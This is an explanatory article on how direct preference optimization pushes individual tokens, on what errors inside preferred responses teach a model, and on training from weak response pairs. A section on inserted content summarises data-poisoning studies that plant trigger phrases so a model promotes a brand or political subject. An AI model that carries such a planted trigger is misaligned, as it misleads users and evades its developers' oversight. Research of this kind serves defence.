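# What language models learn from errors inside preferred responses

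## How a comparison of two responses acts on each token

Preference training is a stage of a language model's development in which it learns from comparisons. A developer collects two responses to the same prompt, a person or another AI system judges which is better, and training makes the model favour that one. Judges compare whole responses, so the preferred response can still contain errors. For example, a summary may be clearer than its rival but misstate a figure. The rejected response may contain correct statements, and the judgement counts against those too. What the model learns from these errors and correct statements depends first on how the training method uses one judgement of two texts to change the probabilities of single words.

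A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

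### From two responses to one loss

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses by raising the probability of each token in them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) says these responses commonly come from either a separate collection or the preferred responses in the preference data. SFT on the preferred responses exposes the model to their errors before preference training begins. If a preferred response gives a wrong date, SFT raises the probability of that date along with the rest of the response, because SFT has no losing response to subtract.

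Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score responses and then used reinforcement learning to move the policy towards high scores. DPO needs neither step. It keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, the reference model, and measures all change against that copy. For a prompt x, let y_w be the preferred response and y_l the rejected one (the letters stand for winner and loser, and many papers say "chosen" for "preferred"). The margin is then

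margin = (log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)) − (log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x))

where π is the probability under the policy and π_ref the probability under the reference model. In words, the margin is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

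Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the policy may move away from the reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. The loss falls as the margin grows, and it contains no term for whether a statement is true.

Because log-probabilities add up along a response, the margin splits into one term per token: the sum of the policy's log-probability changes over the preferred tokens, minus the same sum over the rejected tokens. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the gradient of the loss in this form. A gradient lists how much a quantity changes as each parameter of the model changes, and training takes a small step against the gradient of the loss. For DPO, that step is proportional to

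β × σ(−β × margin) × (sum of preferred-token gradients − sum of rejected-token gradients)

where each token gradient is the gradient of that token's log-probability. Every token of the preferred response therefore enters with the same positive coefficient, and every token of the rejected response enters with the same coefficient and a minus sign. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, the margin is 0, and σ(0) is one half. With β at 0.1, the coefficient is 0.05. It shrinks as the policy learns the pair (at a margin of 20 it is about 0.012) and rises towards 0.1 for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, since a version without it could make the model degenerate. But the weight only varies between pairs. Within a pair, a wrong date and a correct name carry the same one.

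Tokens with equal coefficients are not affected equally, as Saini and colleagues point out. If a token has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −q with respect to the logit of any other token with probability q. At the start of training, a preferred token therefore receives a push of 0.05 × (1 − p) on its own logit, which is 0.005 for a token at probability 0.9 and 0.04 for one at 0.2. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that the absolute values of this gradient sum to 2(1 − p) over all logits, so tokens the model already predicts confidently contribute almost nothing and a few surprising tokens dominate the total.

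When another model or a person wrote the preferred response, it may contain a false claim that the policy would rarely have made, and that claim gets a large push because it is unlikely. A true claim that the policy does not know gets the same large push, which is how the policy can learn from the pair at all. An upward push fades as p approaches 1, but a downward push grows as p falls, and only the pair's shrinking coefficient slows it.

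### One pair, token by token

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the year of its founding, and the data contain this pair:

- Preferred: "The capital is Canberra, founded in 1927"
- Rejected: "The capital is Sydney, founded in 1788"

The judge prefers the first response because it names the right city, but the response gives the wrong date. Canberra was founded in 1913, and 1927 is when parliament moved there. The rejected response names the wrong city but gives the correct year for Sydney, 1788. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats each word and each year as one token. The table gives illustrative starting probabilities and the push that each token's own term puts on its logit, with the coefficient at 0.05.

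| Tokens (preferred / rejected) | Probability, preferred | Push, preferred | Probability, rejected | Push, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is | identical | cancels | identical | cancels |
| Canberra / Sydney | 0.7 | +0.015 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| founded / founded | 0.9 | +0.005 | 0.8 | −0.01 |
| 1927 / 1788 | 0.2 | +0.04 | 0.9 | −0.005 |

The gradients from the opening cancel exactly. Both responses start with the same three tokens after the same context, so each token's gradient is added once and subtracted once.

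At the next position the responses differ but the context is still the same, so both terms act on the same logits. Here the comparison has the effect the judge intended. Pushing Sydney down also raises its competitors' logits, which adds 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 to Canberra's and brings its total change to 0.05. By the same reasoning, Sydney's total change is −0.05, and the two terms cancel for every other city.

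The words "founded in" appear in both responses, but they follow Canberra in one and Sydney in the other. Because the policy predicts them from different contexts, their gradients are similar but not equal. They cancel only in part, and the remainder may not favour the preferred response. In the table, "founded" gets +0.005 on one side and −0.01 on the other, because the policy gave the word a lower probability after Sydney and the gradient there is larger. If both predictions relied on exactly the same parameters, the net push would be −0.005, and training would make "founded" less likely in the preferred response, even though nothing is wrong with the word there.

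The year 1927 has no counterpart in the same context, so it receives the full push of 0.04, eight times the size of the push on 1788. Raising the logit of 1927 also lowers the logits of the other tokens at that position. If the policy gave the correct year, 1913, a probability of 0.6 after "Canberra, founded in", then the logit of 1913 receives a push of −0.03, even though 1913 appears in neither response. The year 1788, a true date for Sydney, is also pushed down, though weakly at first because the policy already gave that date a high probability. Dutulescu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a rejected solution to a mathematics problem, in which standard DPO penalises the correct arithmetic along with the one wrong operand.

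The effect on the date also depends on the rejected response. If that response contains the same error and reads "The capital is Sydney, founded in 1927", training pushes the probability of 1927 up in the preferred response and down in the rejected one. If that probability is 0.2 after Canberra and 0.05 after Sydney, the pushes are +0.04 and −0.0475, and the error could even become slightly less likely, depending on how far the two predictions share parameters. If the error comes before the responses diverge, as in "Founded in 1927, the capital is Canberra" and "Founded in 1927, the capital is Sydney", the pushes cancel exactly and the pair has no direct effect on the wrong year.

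If only the rejected response contains the error, the pair becomes "The capital is Canberra, founded in 1913" (preferred) and "The capital is Canberra, founded in 1927" (rejected). Everything before the year cancels, and the comparison puts +0.05 on the logit of 1913 and −0.05 on that of 1927. The original pair did harm because the flawed token was in the preferred response and nothing in the rejected response offset it.

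Real pairs seldom match word for word like this. Their overlap consists mostly of very common tokens scattered through different sentences. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements on assistant conversations, Saini and colleagues found that 69 token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap within pairs. Cancellation is therefore likely to be partial for most shared text. It is exact only for an identical opening.

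### Why a token can move against its label

So far the arithmetic has mostly followed pushes on the logits at one position. The parameters behind those logits serve every position in every response, so a step that raises one token moves others as well. A short derivation gives the size of this effect. Let g_t be the gradient of the log-probability of some token t, and let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the whole preferred response and the whole rejected response. One training step with step size η changes the parameters by η × c × (g_w − g_l), where c is the pair's coefficient, 0.05 at the start. For a small step, the change in the token's log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters:

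change in log π(t) ≈ η × c × g_t · (g_w − g_l)

The inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule for whole responses, and the same expansion works for any token, including tokens that occur in neither response. This rule is part of the wider study of learning dynamics, the term Ren and Sutherland (2024) use in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* for how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others.

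The gradient g_w is the sum of the gradients of all the preferred tokens. If t is one of them, g_w includes g_t and so contributes g_t · g_t, which is never negative. This is the only contribution whose sign the label guarantees. Other preferred tokens with similar gradients raise t's probability, and rejected tokens with similar gradients lower it. If the effect of the rejected tokens outweighs all the other contributions, t becomes less likely even though it is preferred. By the same reasoning, a rejected token can become more likely.

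In the Canberra pair, "founded" is a good candidate for a drop in probability. Its own contribution is small because the policy already gave it a probability of 0.9, and the rejected response contains a near twin with a larger gradient. The wrong year makes a large contribution of its own and has no such twin. The rule therefore gives some reason to expect that flawed tokens will move in the direction the label indicates more reliably than the correct, ordinary words around them, at least where the flaw is specific to the preferred response.

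The same rule applies to whole responses. The log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l, and that of the rejected response in proportion to g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l. If g_w · g_w = 4, g_l · g_l = 9 and g_w · g_l = 5, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −1 unit and the rejected response's by −4 units. Both responses become less likely, but the loss still improves because the margin between them grows by 3 units. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement, and they observed that the rejected gradient is often larger than the preferred one, as it is in this example.

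Later work calls the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on the small model Pythia-410M lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35. A drop of 11.90 makes a response roughly 150,000 times less likely.

Yuan and colleagues also worked out where in a response the fall occurs. They considered two responses that differ in a single token in the middle, and simplified the model so that training adjusts the logits directly. Tokens before the difference do not change. At the difference, the preferred token rises by an amount proportional to 1 − p + q, where p is its probability and q is that of the rejected token. (The printed theorem swaps p and q, but the proof gives this order.) After the difference, every shared token in the preferred response falls if the model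 finds the shared tokens more likely in that response than in the rejected one. The token "founded" in the table is an example. The total fall increases with the length of the shared ending.

They then tested the prediction on GPT-2 small. The preferred response named the correct sentiment of a short statement, and the rejected response named the opposite one. The responses ranged from the label alone to the label followed by a long phrase that both responses shared. The probability of the preferred response rose only when it was the label alone, and it fell further with a long shared ending than with a short one. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of identical words in the two responses were far more similar, in some cases almost parallel. Consistent with this, Saini and colleagues found in larger models that the gradients of preferred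 and rejected responses were less alike when the most frequent tokens were left out, at every stage of training they measured.

The rule is an approximation, and it failed in part of the GPT-2 experiment. For the versions with a shared ending, the measured gradients met the condition for the preferred response's probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation was too inaccurate in those cases. The probability of the differing token can also fall, since their proof for one-token responses holds most of the network fixed. Razin and colleagues trained several models on a single prompt with one-token responses, and the probability of the preferred token dropped.

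### What many comparisons add

A dataset contains thousands of pairs, and their effects on a token's probability add up. If "Canberra, founded in 1927" occurs about as often in rejected responses as in preferred ones, the effects on the year roughly cancel. If judges catch the mistake often enough to make it more common in rejected responses, training lowers the year's probability, even though nobody marked the year as wrong. DPO can therefore learn something about where errors are, even with the same coefficient on every token.

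How much it learns is less clear. One way to check is to compute each token's implicit reward, which is β times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, found that a model trained with DPO singled out the erroneous tokens in a summary. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows errors standing out less clearly, with rewards nearly uniform across tokens, though somewhat lower for several wrong tokens in the losing response. Both results are visualisations of individual responses, so they provide little evidence about how often DPO finds an error, and even less about errors that were in the preferred responses during training. The result also depends on when the reward is measured. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the implicit reward through a DPO run and found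 limited overlap between the tokens with the largest values early in training and those at the end.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model also applies one score to a whole response. The developer trains the reward model on the same kind of pairs, then lets the policy write its own responses and reinforces those that score well. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) describe how the score arrives only at the last token while the optimisation runs token by token, so a wrong date in a high-scoring response is reinforced with the rest. Averaging over many samples can correct this. Suppose the policy writes 100 answers that all name Canberra, 60 with the year 1913 and 40 with 1927, and the reward model gives the first group 1.0 and the second 0.4. The average is 0.76, so each answer with 1913 counts +0.24 and each answer with 1927 counts −0.36. Over the 100 answers, the pushes on "The capital is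 Canberra" sum to zero, while 1913 becomes more likely and 1927 less likely. This works only if the reward model gives the error a lower score. Yuan and colleagues point out that reward models train on the same kind of margin and inherit its ambiguity, even though the preference pairs never update the policy directly. If the reward model scores both years alike, these samples don't push the policy towards either date. If it has learned from pairs like the Canberra one to favour 1927, the same averaging makes the error more likely.

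## What false sentences in preferred responses cost

Training on many comparisons can, in principle, teach a model which claims are false even though each label covers a whole response. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how much the false claims inside preferred responses hinder the model. They trained one model on its own answers in two ways. One run used ordinary DPO. The other used a mask to exclude from the loss the false sentences in preferred responses and the true sentences in rejected ones.

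### How Mask-DPO works

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used 8,046 training questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, and 177 test questions on other topics. The model wrote 32 answers to each training question. Researchers call such answers on-policy because they come from the model being trained.

A second model, ANAH-v2 (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), then labelled every sentence in three steps. It determines whether the sentence contains a checkable fact, extracts the relevant passages from a reference document, and compares the sentence with them to assign one of four labels: no fact, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. (A "hallucination" is a plausible statement that is false or lacks support.) Mask-DPO treats the first two labels as correct and the last two as false, so a "false" sentence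 may be one that the document neither confirms nor contradicts. ANAH-v2 was right 89.55% of the time on held-out sentences with human-checked labels.

An answer's score is the share of its sentences that count as correct. The highest-scoring of the 32 answers becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Gu and colleagues discard a pair if the preferred response has no correct sentence or the rejected one has no false sentence, because the mask would then remove every sentence from that side of the loss.

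DPO's margin is a sum over tokens, so it is also a sum over sentences. Write d(s) for the change in the log-probability of sentence s relative to the reference model, given the prompt and the sentences before it. The masked version keeps only some of these terms:

masked margin = (sum of d(s) over correct preferred sentences) − (sum of d(s) over false rejected sentences)

This masked margin replaces the ordinary one in the DPO loss.

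A masked sentence has no term in the loss, but it stays in the text, so the model still predicts every later sentence with it in context. If the second sentence of a biography gives the wrong birthplace and the third is true, training with the second masked still teaches the model to write the third after the wrong birthplace. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a study of models that describe images, criticises Mask-DPO on this point. In its experiments, the choice of context not included in the loss had a large effect on the outcome.

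### Most of the gain comes with the errors left in

Gu and colleagues scored the test answers with ANAH-v2 and with FactScore, which splits a text into single claims and checks each one. The sentence counts below are ANAH-v2's totals for all 177 answers, averaged over repeated runs for the two trained models.

| Training | Correct sentences | False sentences | Score by ANAH-v2 | Score by FactScore |
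|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| DPO with mask | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Ordinary DPO gained 19.25 points on ANAH-v2's measure with every false sentence still in the loss, and the mask added another 9.09. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from ordinary DPO, which needed sentence labels only to rank the answers.

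Roughly one sentence in four of the preferred responses was false, if the training questions were about as hard as the test questions. The paper does not report this share, but when ANAH-v2 picks the best of 32 answers that the untrained model gives to each test question, the chosen answers score 76.30%. The true share of false sentences is probably higher than one in four, because picking the top score out of 32 favours answers whose errors ANAH-v2 missed.

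Ordinary DPO can still work on such data because false statements are more common in the rejected responses, so training lowers their probability more often than it raises it. Choosing the best and worst of 32 answers by accuracy makes this imbalance large. Human judges also weigh clarity and completeness, so the imbalance is likely to be smaller in their pairs, and errors in the preferred responses may do more harm.

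In the paper's data-scaling experiment, masked training scored 65.04% with a third of the topics and 71.56% with two thirds. Ordinary DPO scored 68.44% with all the topics, about halfway between those two scores. Training without the mask therefore lowered the score about as much as removing half the topics would have.

Earlier work had shown that ordinary DPO works despite many errors in preferred responses. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, which Gu and colleagues use as a baseline. Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies per person from Llama-1-7B, scored them with FactScore, and trained on every pair with unequal scores. Even the second-worst biography therefore served as the preferred response when paired with the worst. The trained model made 3.75 false claims per biography, compared with 12.16 for a model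 that had only imitated the samples, and 14.81 correct claims, compared with 13.78. Human fact-checkers also found an improvement, rating 84.6% of the trained model's claims as accurate, against 58.2% before.

In the Mask-DPO experiments, FactTune scored 56.83% by ANAH-v2 and 22.67% by FactScore. It uses the same loss as the unmasked run in the table. Gu and colleagues say the main difference is that FactTune ranks answers with FactScore, while their own run ranks them with ANAH-v2. The unmasked run scored 11.6 points higher than FactTune by ANAH-v2, a larger gain than the mask added. Choosing poorly which tokens to keep can also be worse than keeping them all. SePO, which picks tokens without error labels, reached only 58.45%, below the unmasked run.

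### How much of the nine points belongs to the errors

ANAH-v2 both built the training data and produced the main score. The mask misses any error that ANAH-v2 cannot detect, and the test then counts that error as correct. Both runs relied on its ranking, but only the masked run learned from its labels for each sentence, so the errors it misses could inflate the mask's measured advantage. Under FactScore, that advantage shrinks to 2.13 points, which is small for 177 questions. Ordinary DPO's gain also shrinks, to 4.00 points, so it is about twice the mask's advantage under either evaluator.

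Part of the difference between the evaluators may come from sentences that make no checkable claims. For example, after masked training, the model ended an answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!" Such a sentence raises the share of correct sentences, but FactScore would ignore it because it counts only claims.

A larger problem for this question is that the mask acts on both responses at once, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a one-sided mask. The nine-point gain therefore combines the effects of no longer rewarding false sentences in preferred responses and no longer penalising true sentences in rejected ones. Compared with ordinary DPO, the mask produced 101 more correct sentences and 45 fewer false ones, and either difference alone would have raised the score to about 73%. The extra correct sentences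 hint that ordinary DPO had been suppressing true statements from rejected responses, although no longer rewarding false sentences could also leave more room for true ones.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives further reason to suspect that rejected responses contribute to the harm. It tests ways of updating what a model knows, using pairs whose rejected responses are often factually correct. All three models scored lower after ordinary DPO than after further pre-training alone. The score fell by 0.359 for Qwen3, where only 13.2% of the rejected responses were wrong, and by 0.011 for Gemma4, where 73.4% were wrong. Three models that differ in other ways are weak evidence for a trend, but the pattern is consistent with harm from penalising true text.

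Work on image descriptions comes closer to testing changes to the preferred response alone. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (2024) compares replacing passages in just the preferred response with replacing them in both responses. Replacing them in both worked better. But this also changes how much the two responses differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of errors in the preferred one.

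One result in *Mask-DPO* suggests that training on the errors need not do lasting damage. Gu and colleagues trained the base Llama-3.1-8B model with SFT on the preferred responses, including their false sentences, and then applied masked DPO. The model scored 76.67%, within a point of the main result. The two runs started from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Fewer false facts and fewer true ones

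A factuality score is the proportion of claims that are correct, so a model can improve it by leaving out claims it is likely to get wrong. On 183 requests for biographies, a task outside the training data, Mask-DPO raised the FactScore result from 30.29% to 39.39%. False facts fell from 31.57 to 15.24 per response, but correct facts also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. Cutting facts at random to reach the same total would have left about 9.5 correct facts and 17.9 false ones, so the model was selective in what it dropped, but its responses still contained 28% fewer correct facts.

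FactTune lost much less on the same task. It kept 15.93 correct facts per response and scored 37.97%, 1.42 points below Mask-DPO. Gu and colleagues report no biography result for their own unmasked run, so the mask's contribution to biography scores is unknown.

The mask probably did not shorten the answers. On the main test set, ordinary DPO cut the total from 937 sentences to about 653, and the masked model wrote 709. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trace the problem to the preference pairs, where more accurate answers tend to be shorter because they omit false statements. DPO then trains the model to be brief as well as accurate. They therefore paired only answers whose lengths were within about 10% of each other. Starting from the same Llama model, they applied SFT and then ordinary DPO, with no mask. On biographies, the share of correct facts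 rose from 25.9% to 46.6%, and the number of correct facts rose slightly, from 10.3 to 12.1.

Those percentages can't be compared with Mask-DPO's, because Chen and colleagues used a different evaluator and trained the model to reason before answering. They do show that accuracy can improve greatly with the errors left in and without a loss of correct detail. But the answers got worse in other ways, and across six test sets GPT-4o judged them better than the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

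### Clean labels do not rescue unsuitable pairs

Gu and colleagues also used the mask with pairs written by another model, InternLM2-7B. The score was 59.43%, which is 18 points below masked training on answers from the model being trained, and 9 points below ordinary DPO on those answers with all their errors. In this experiment, switching to another model's responses, even with their false sentences masked, did more harm than leaving false sentences in the trained model's own preferred responses.

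In another experiment, the model had a reference document while it wrote the preferred responses, but not the rejected ones. After masked training on these pairs, the score fell to 39.43%, below the untrained model's, and the average answer grew from about 5 sentences to more than 12. This result is more surprising because the document should have made the preferred responses more accurate. *FLAME* (2024) reports the same pattern for biographies. Preferred responses written with retrieved documents were more factual, yet DPO on them made the model hallucinate more.

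Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the prompts is the cause. A likely mechanism is that training rewards the model for stating details it could only have gotten from the document, without giving it the document, so it learns to answer new questions just as specifically with nothing to base the details on. A preferred response can therefore teach the model to make things up even when every sentence in it is true.

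Variety among the answers also matters. When Gu and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from the default of 0.8 to 0.5, which makes answers more alike, masked training scored 67.96%, about the same as ordinary DPO at the default temperature.

### Inserting known content

The direct way to measure the effect of an error would be to add known false statements to preferred responses only, train on the altered pairs, and count how often the model repeats those statements. No published study appears to have done this with factual errors. *SeaPO* (2025) inserts errors into rejected responses instead. DPO on those pairs improved the average result by almost 4 points, which is consistent with DPO making the rejected errors less likely but does not test the effect of errors in preferred responses.

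The closest experiments on preferred responses come from research on data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that the preferred response mentioned a particular brand or political subject. It left the rejected responses unchanged and added a fixed phrase to the prompts of the altered pairs. After DPO, it measured how much more often each of 22 models mentioned the subject when a new prompt contained the phrase. The average increase across four subjects ranged from 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.90 for Qwen-1.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 18.42, and the increases for individual subjects ranged from 0.75 to 47.04.

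Content can therefore pass from preferred responses into a model's writing through preference training alone, since Fu and colleagues left the SFT stage unaltered. Their set-up was close to the worst case, though, because the same addition recurred across many preferred responses and the paired rejected responses provided no systematic training signal against it. The errors in Mask-DPO's data varied from answer to answer and were more common in the rejected responses. Mentioning a brand also does not require a model to contradict facts it has learned, as stating a false date might.

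Learning to rank the altered text higher is also easier than learning to write it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with DPO gave the altered preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% and 99.6% of pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the responses they wrote for new prompts.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varies the quality of whole preferred responses while keeping the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses constant. It finds that the quality of the preferred responses affects the trained model more than the size of the gap does. Low-quality responses differ from good ones in much more than their factual errors, so this finding doesn't measure the effect of the errors alone.

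## Training on pairs in which both responses are weak

Ordinary DPO made a model more accurate even though the preferred responses contained many false sentences, because the rejected ones contained even more. A preferred response may therefore only need to be better than the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this is often enough. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the "delta") even if it could already write something as good as the preferred one. By their definition, this happens when SFT on the preferred responses harms the model or leaves it unchanged, while preference training on the same pairs makes the model better than those responses.

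### Preferred responses below the model's own level

Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses from many models, with quality scores from GPT-4. They removed the responses of every model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. They trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs, separately with SFT, which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses, and with DPO, which trains it to favor them over the worse ones. SFT clearly lowered both models' average scores on eight benchmarks, while DPO raised them slightly. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.9 before training, 56.1 after SFT and 64.5 after DPO. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-3B were 57.8, 54.0 and 59.0.

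A second experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9. Geng and colleagues generated responses with an exact number of sections and trained the model on different combinations of these responses.

| Training | Sections in preferred response | Sections in rejected response | Sections the model wrote afterwards |
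|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised the model's count to 81.1 sections, far beyond anything in the data. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the model put almost every word in bold, which did not make the response better. The pairs rewarded having more sections without setting a limit. Section count may also be unusually easy to increase, since SFT on nine-section responses also produced more than nine.

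The bottom row is the most directly relevant to errors. By this measure, a response with three sections is poor, and SFT on such responses made the model worse. When the rejected responses had the same shortcoming, DPO barely changed the model.

To test general quality, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 50,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. No preferred response could therefore be better than what the model already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. These effects are small, but because reversing the labels lowered the score, the gain does not look like a side effect that any DPO training would produce.

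### Replacing a much stronger dataset

The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o judge them. Geng and colleagues started from the same checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and kept the prompts, but they had Qwen-2.5-3B write every preferred response and Qwen-2.5-1.5B every rejected one. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's response was better.

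Training on these pairs raised the student's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the weak preferred responses 3.98 out of 5 on average and the original ones 4.44. The 3B model that wrote the weak preferred responses scores only 57.5 on the benchmarks, well below the trained student. With pairs from two small Llama models, the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the Llama model that wrote the preferred responses reaches only 75.7%.

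Many individual labels in such data are wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9, so changing the labels they disagreed on brought no overall gain. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known answers. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had exactly one response that matched the known answer. Among those pairs, the size rule favored the correct response 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks, so training rewarded the wrong answer in about a third of those reasoning pairs.

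In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately included pairs in which the preferred solution was wrong. They took one model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems and trained a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on four kinds of pair, named here with the preferred solution first: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. The larger model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training. Afterwards it scored between 71.9%, with wrong over wrong, and 73.0%, with right over wrong. Even wrong over right improved the score. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer, since a solution can go wrong in one line and be sound in the rest. But because wrong over right also helped, some of the gain must come from something other than correctness, and differences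 of about one point are too small to identify it.

Developers have since adopted the approach. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes taking responses that no longer helped as SFT data and pairing them with worse ones.

### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. They represent each model and the truth as arrows in a space with many dimensions. The smaller the angle between a model's arrow and the true one, the more accurate the model. A student learns from two teachers, both of which may be less accurate than the student. For each input, training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's label less likely. If the teachers give the same label, right or wrong, the two effects cancel.

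On average, the student's arrow therefore moves along the difference between the teachers' arrows. The better teacher points more towards the truth, so this difference has a part that points the right way, however poor both teachers are. It also has a sideways part, which comes from the errors on which the teachers differ. The student can improve if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

Here α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles between the truth and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, respectively. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's error. It is large when the better teacher makes the student's mistakes more strongly than the worse teacher does. Errors in unrelated directions do not make the condition harder to meet, and errors opposite to the student's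 make it easier.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

However, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the teachers' errors in this example are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the student peaks at about 80.2%, and training for much longer lowers it towards 57%, below both teachers. Weak pairs work best in this model when both teachers err in the same direction, because most of the sideways part then cancels and the peak rises to about 87%.

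The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same text and pick up many of the same misconceptions, so a small teacher model's errors could easily match the student's. A misconception that both teachers share equally does no harm here, but a mistake that the student already tends to make could do harm if the preferred teacher makes it more often than the rejected one.

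### Where weak pairs fail

To find the limits, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always preferred the larger model's response. The student's average score rose with the quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairs whose preferred responses came from the 1.5B model, which scores 11.4 points below the student, helped less than expected for their quality gap. Once the preferred responses came from a model about as good as the student, better ones added little.

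Good preferred responses do not guarantee a good result either. Two datasets left the student worse than it was without preference training. In both, the 72B model wrote the preferred responses, which were the best in the study, and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues saw both the preferred and the rejected responses become less likely during training, and they suspect that DPO was suppressing text better than the student's own.

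Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report much broader failure. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on responses from various fixed pairs of models, again treating the larger model's response as the preferred one. Its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original dataset, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised the average by 4.80 points.

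Their explanation is that every habit on which the two models differ helps to predict the label. If a trait appears in a share p_c of the preferred responses and a share p_r of the rejected ones, a guess based on that trait alone is right with probability

½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

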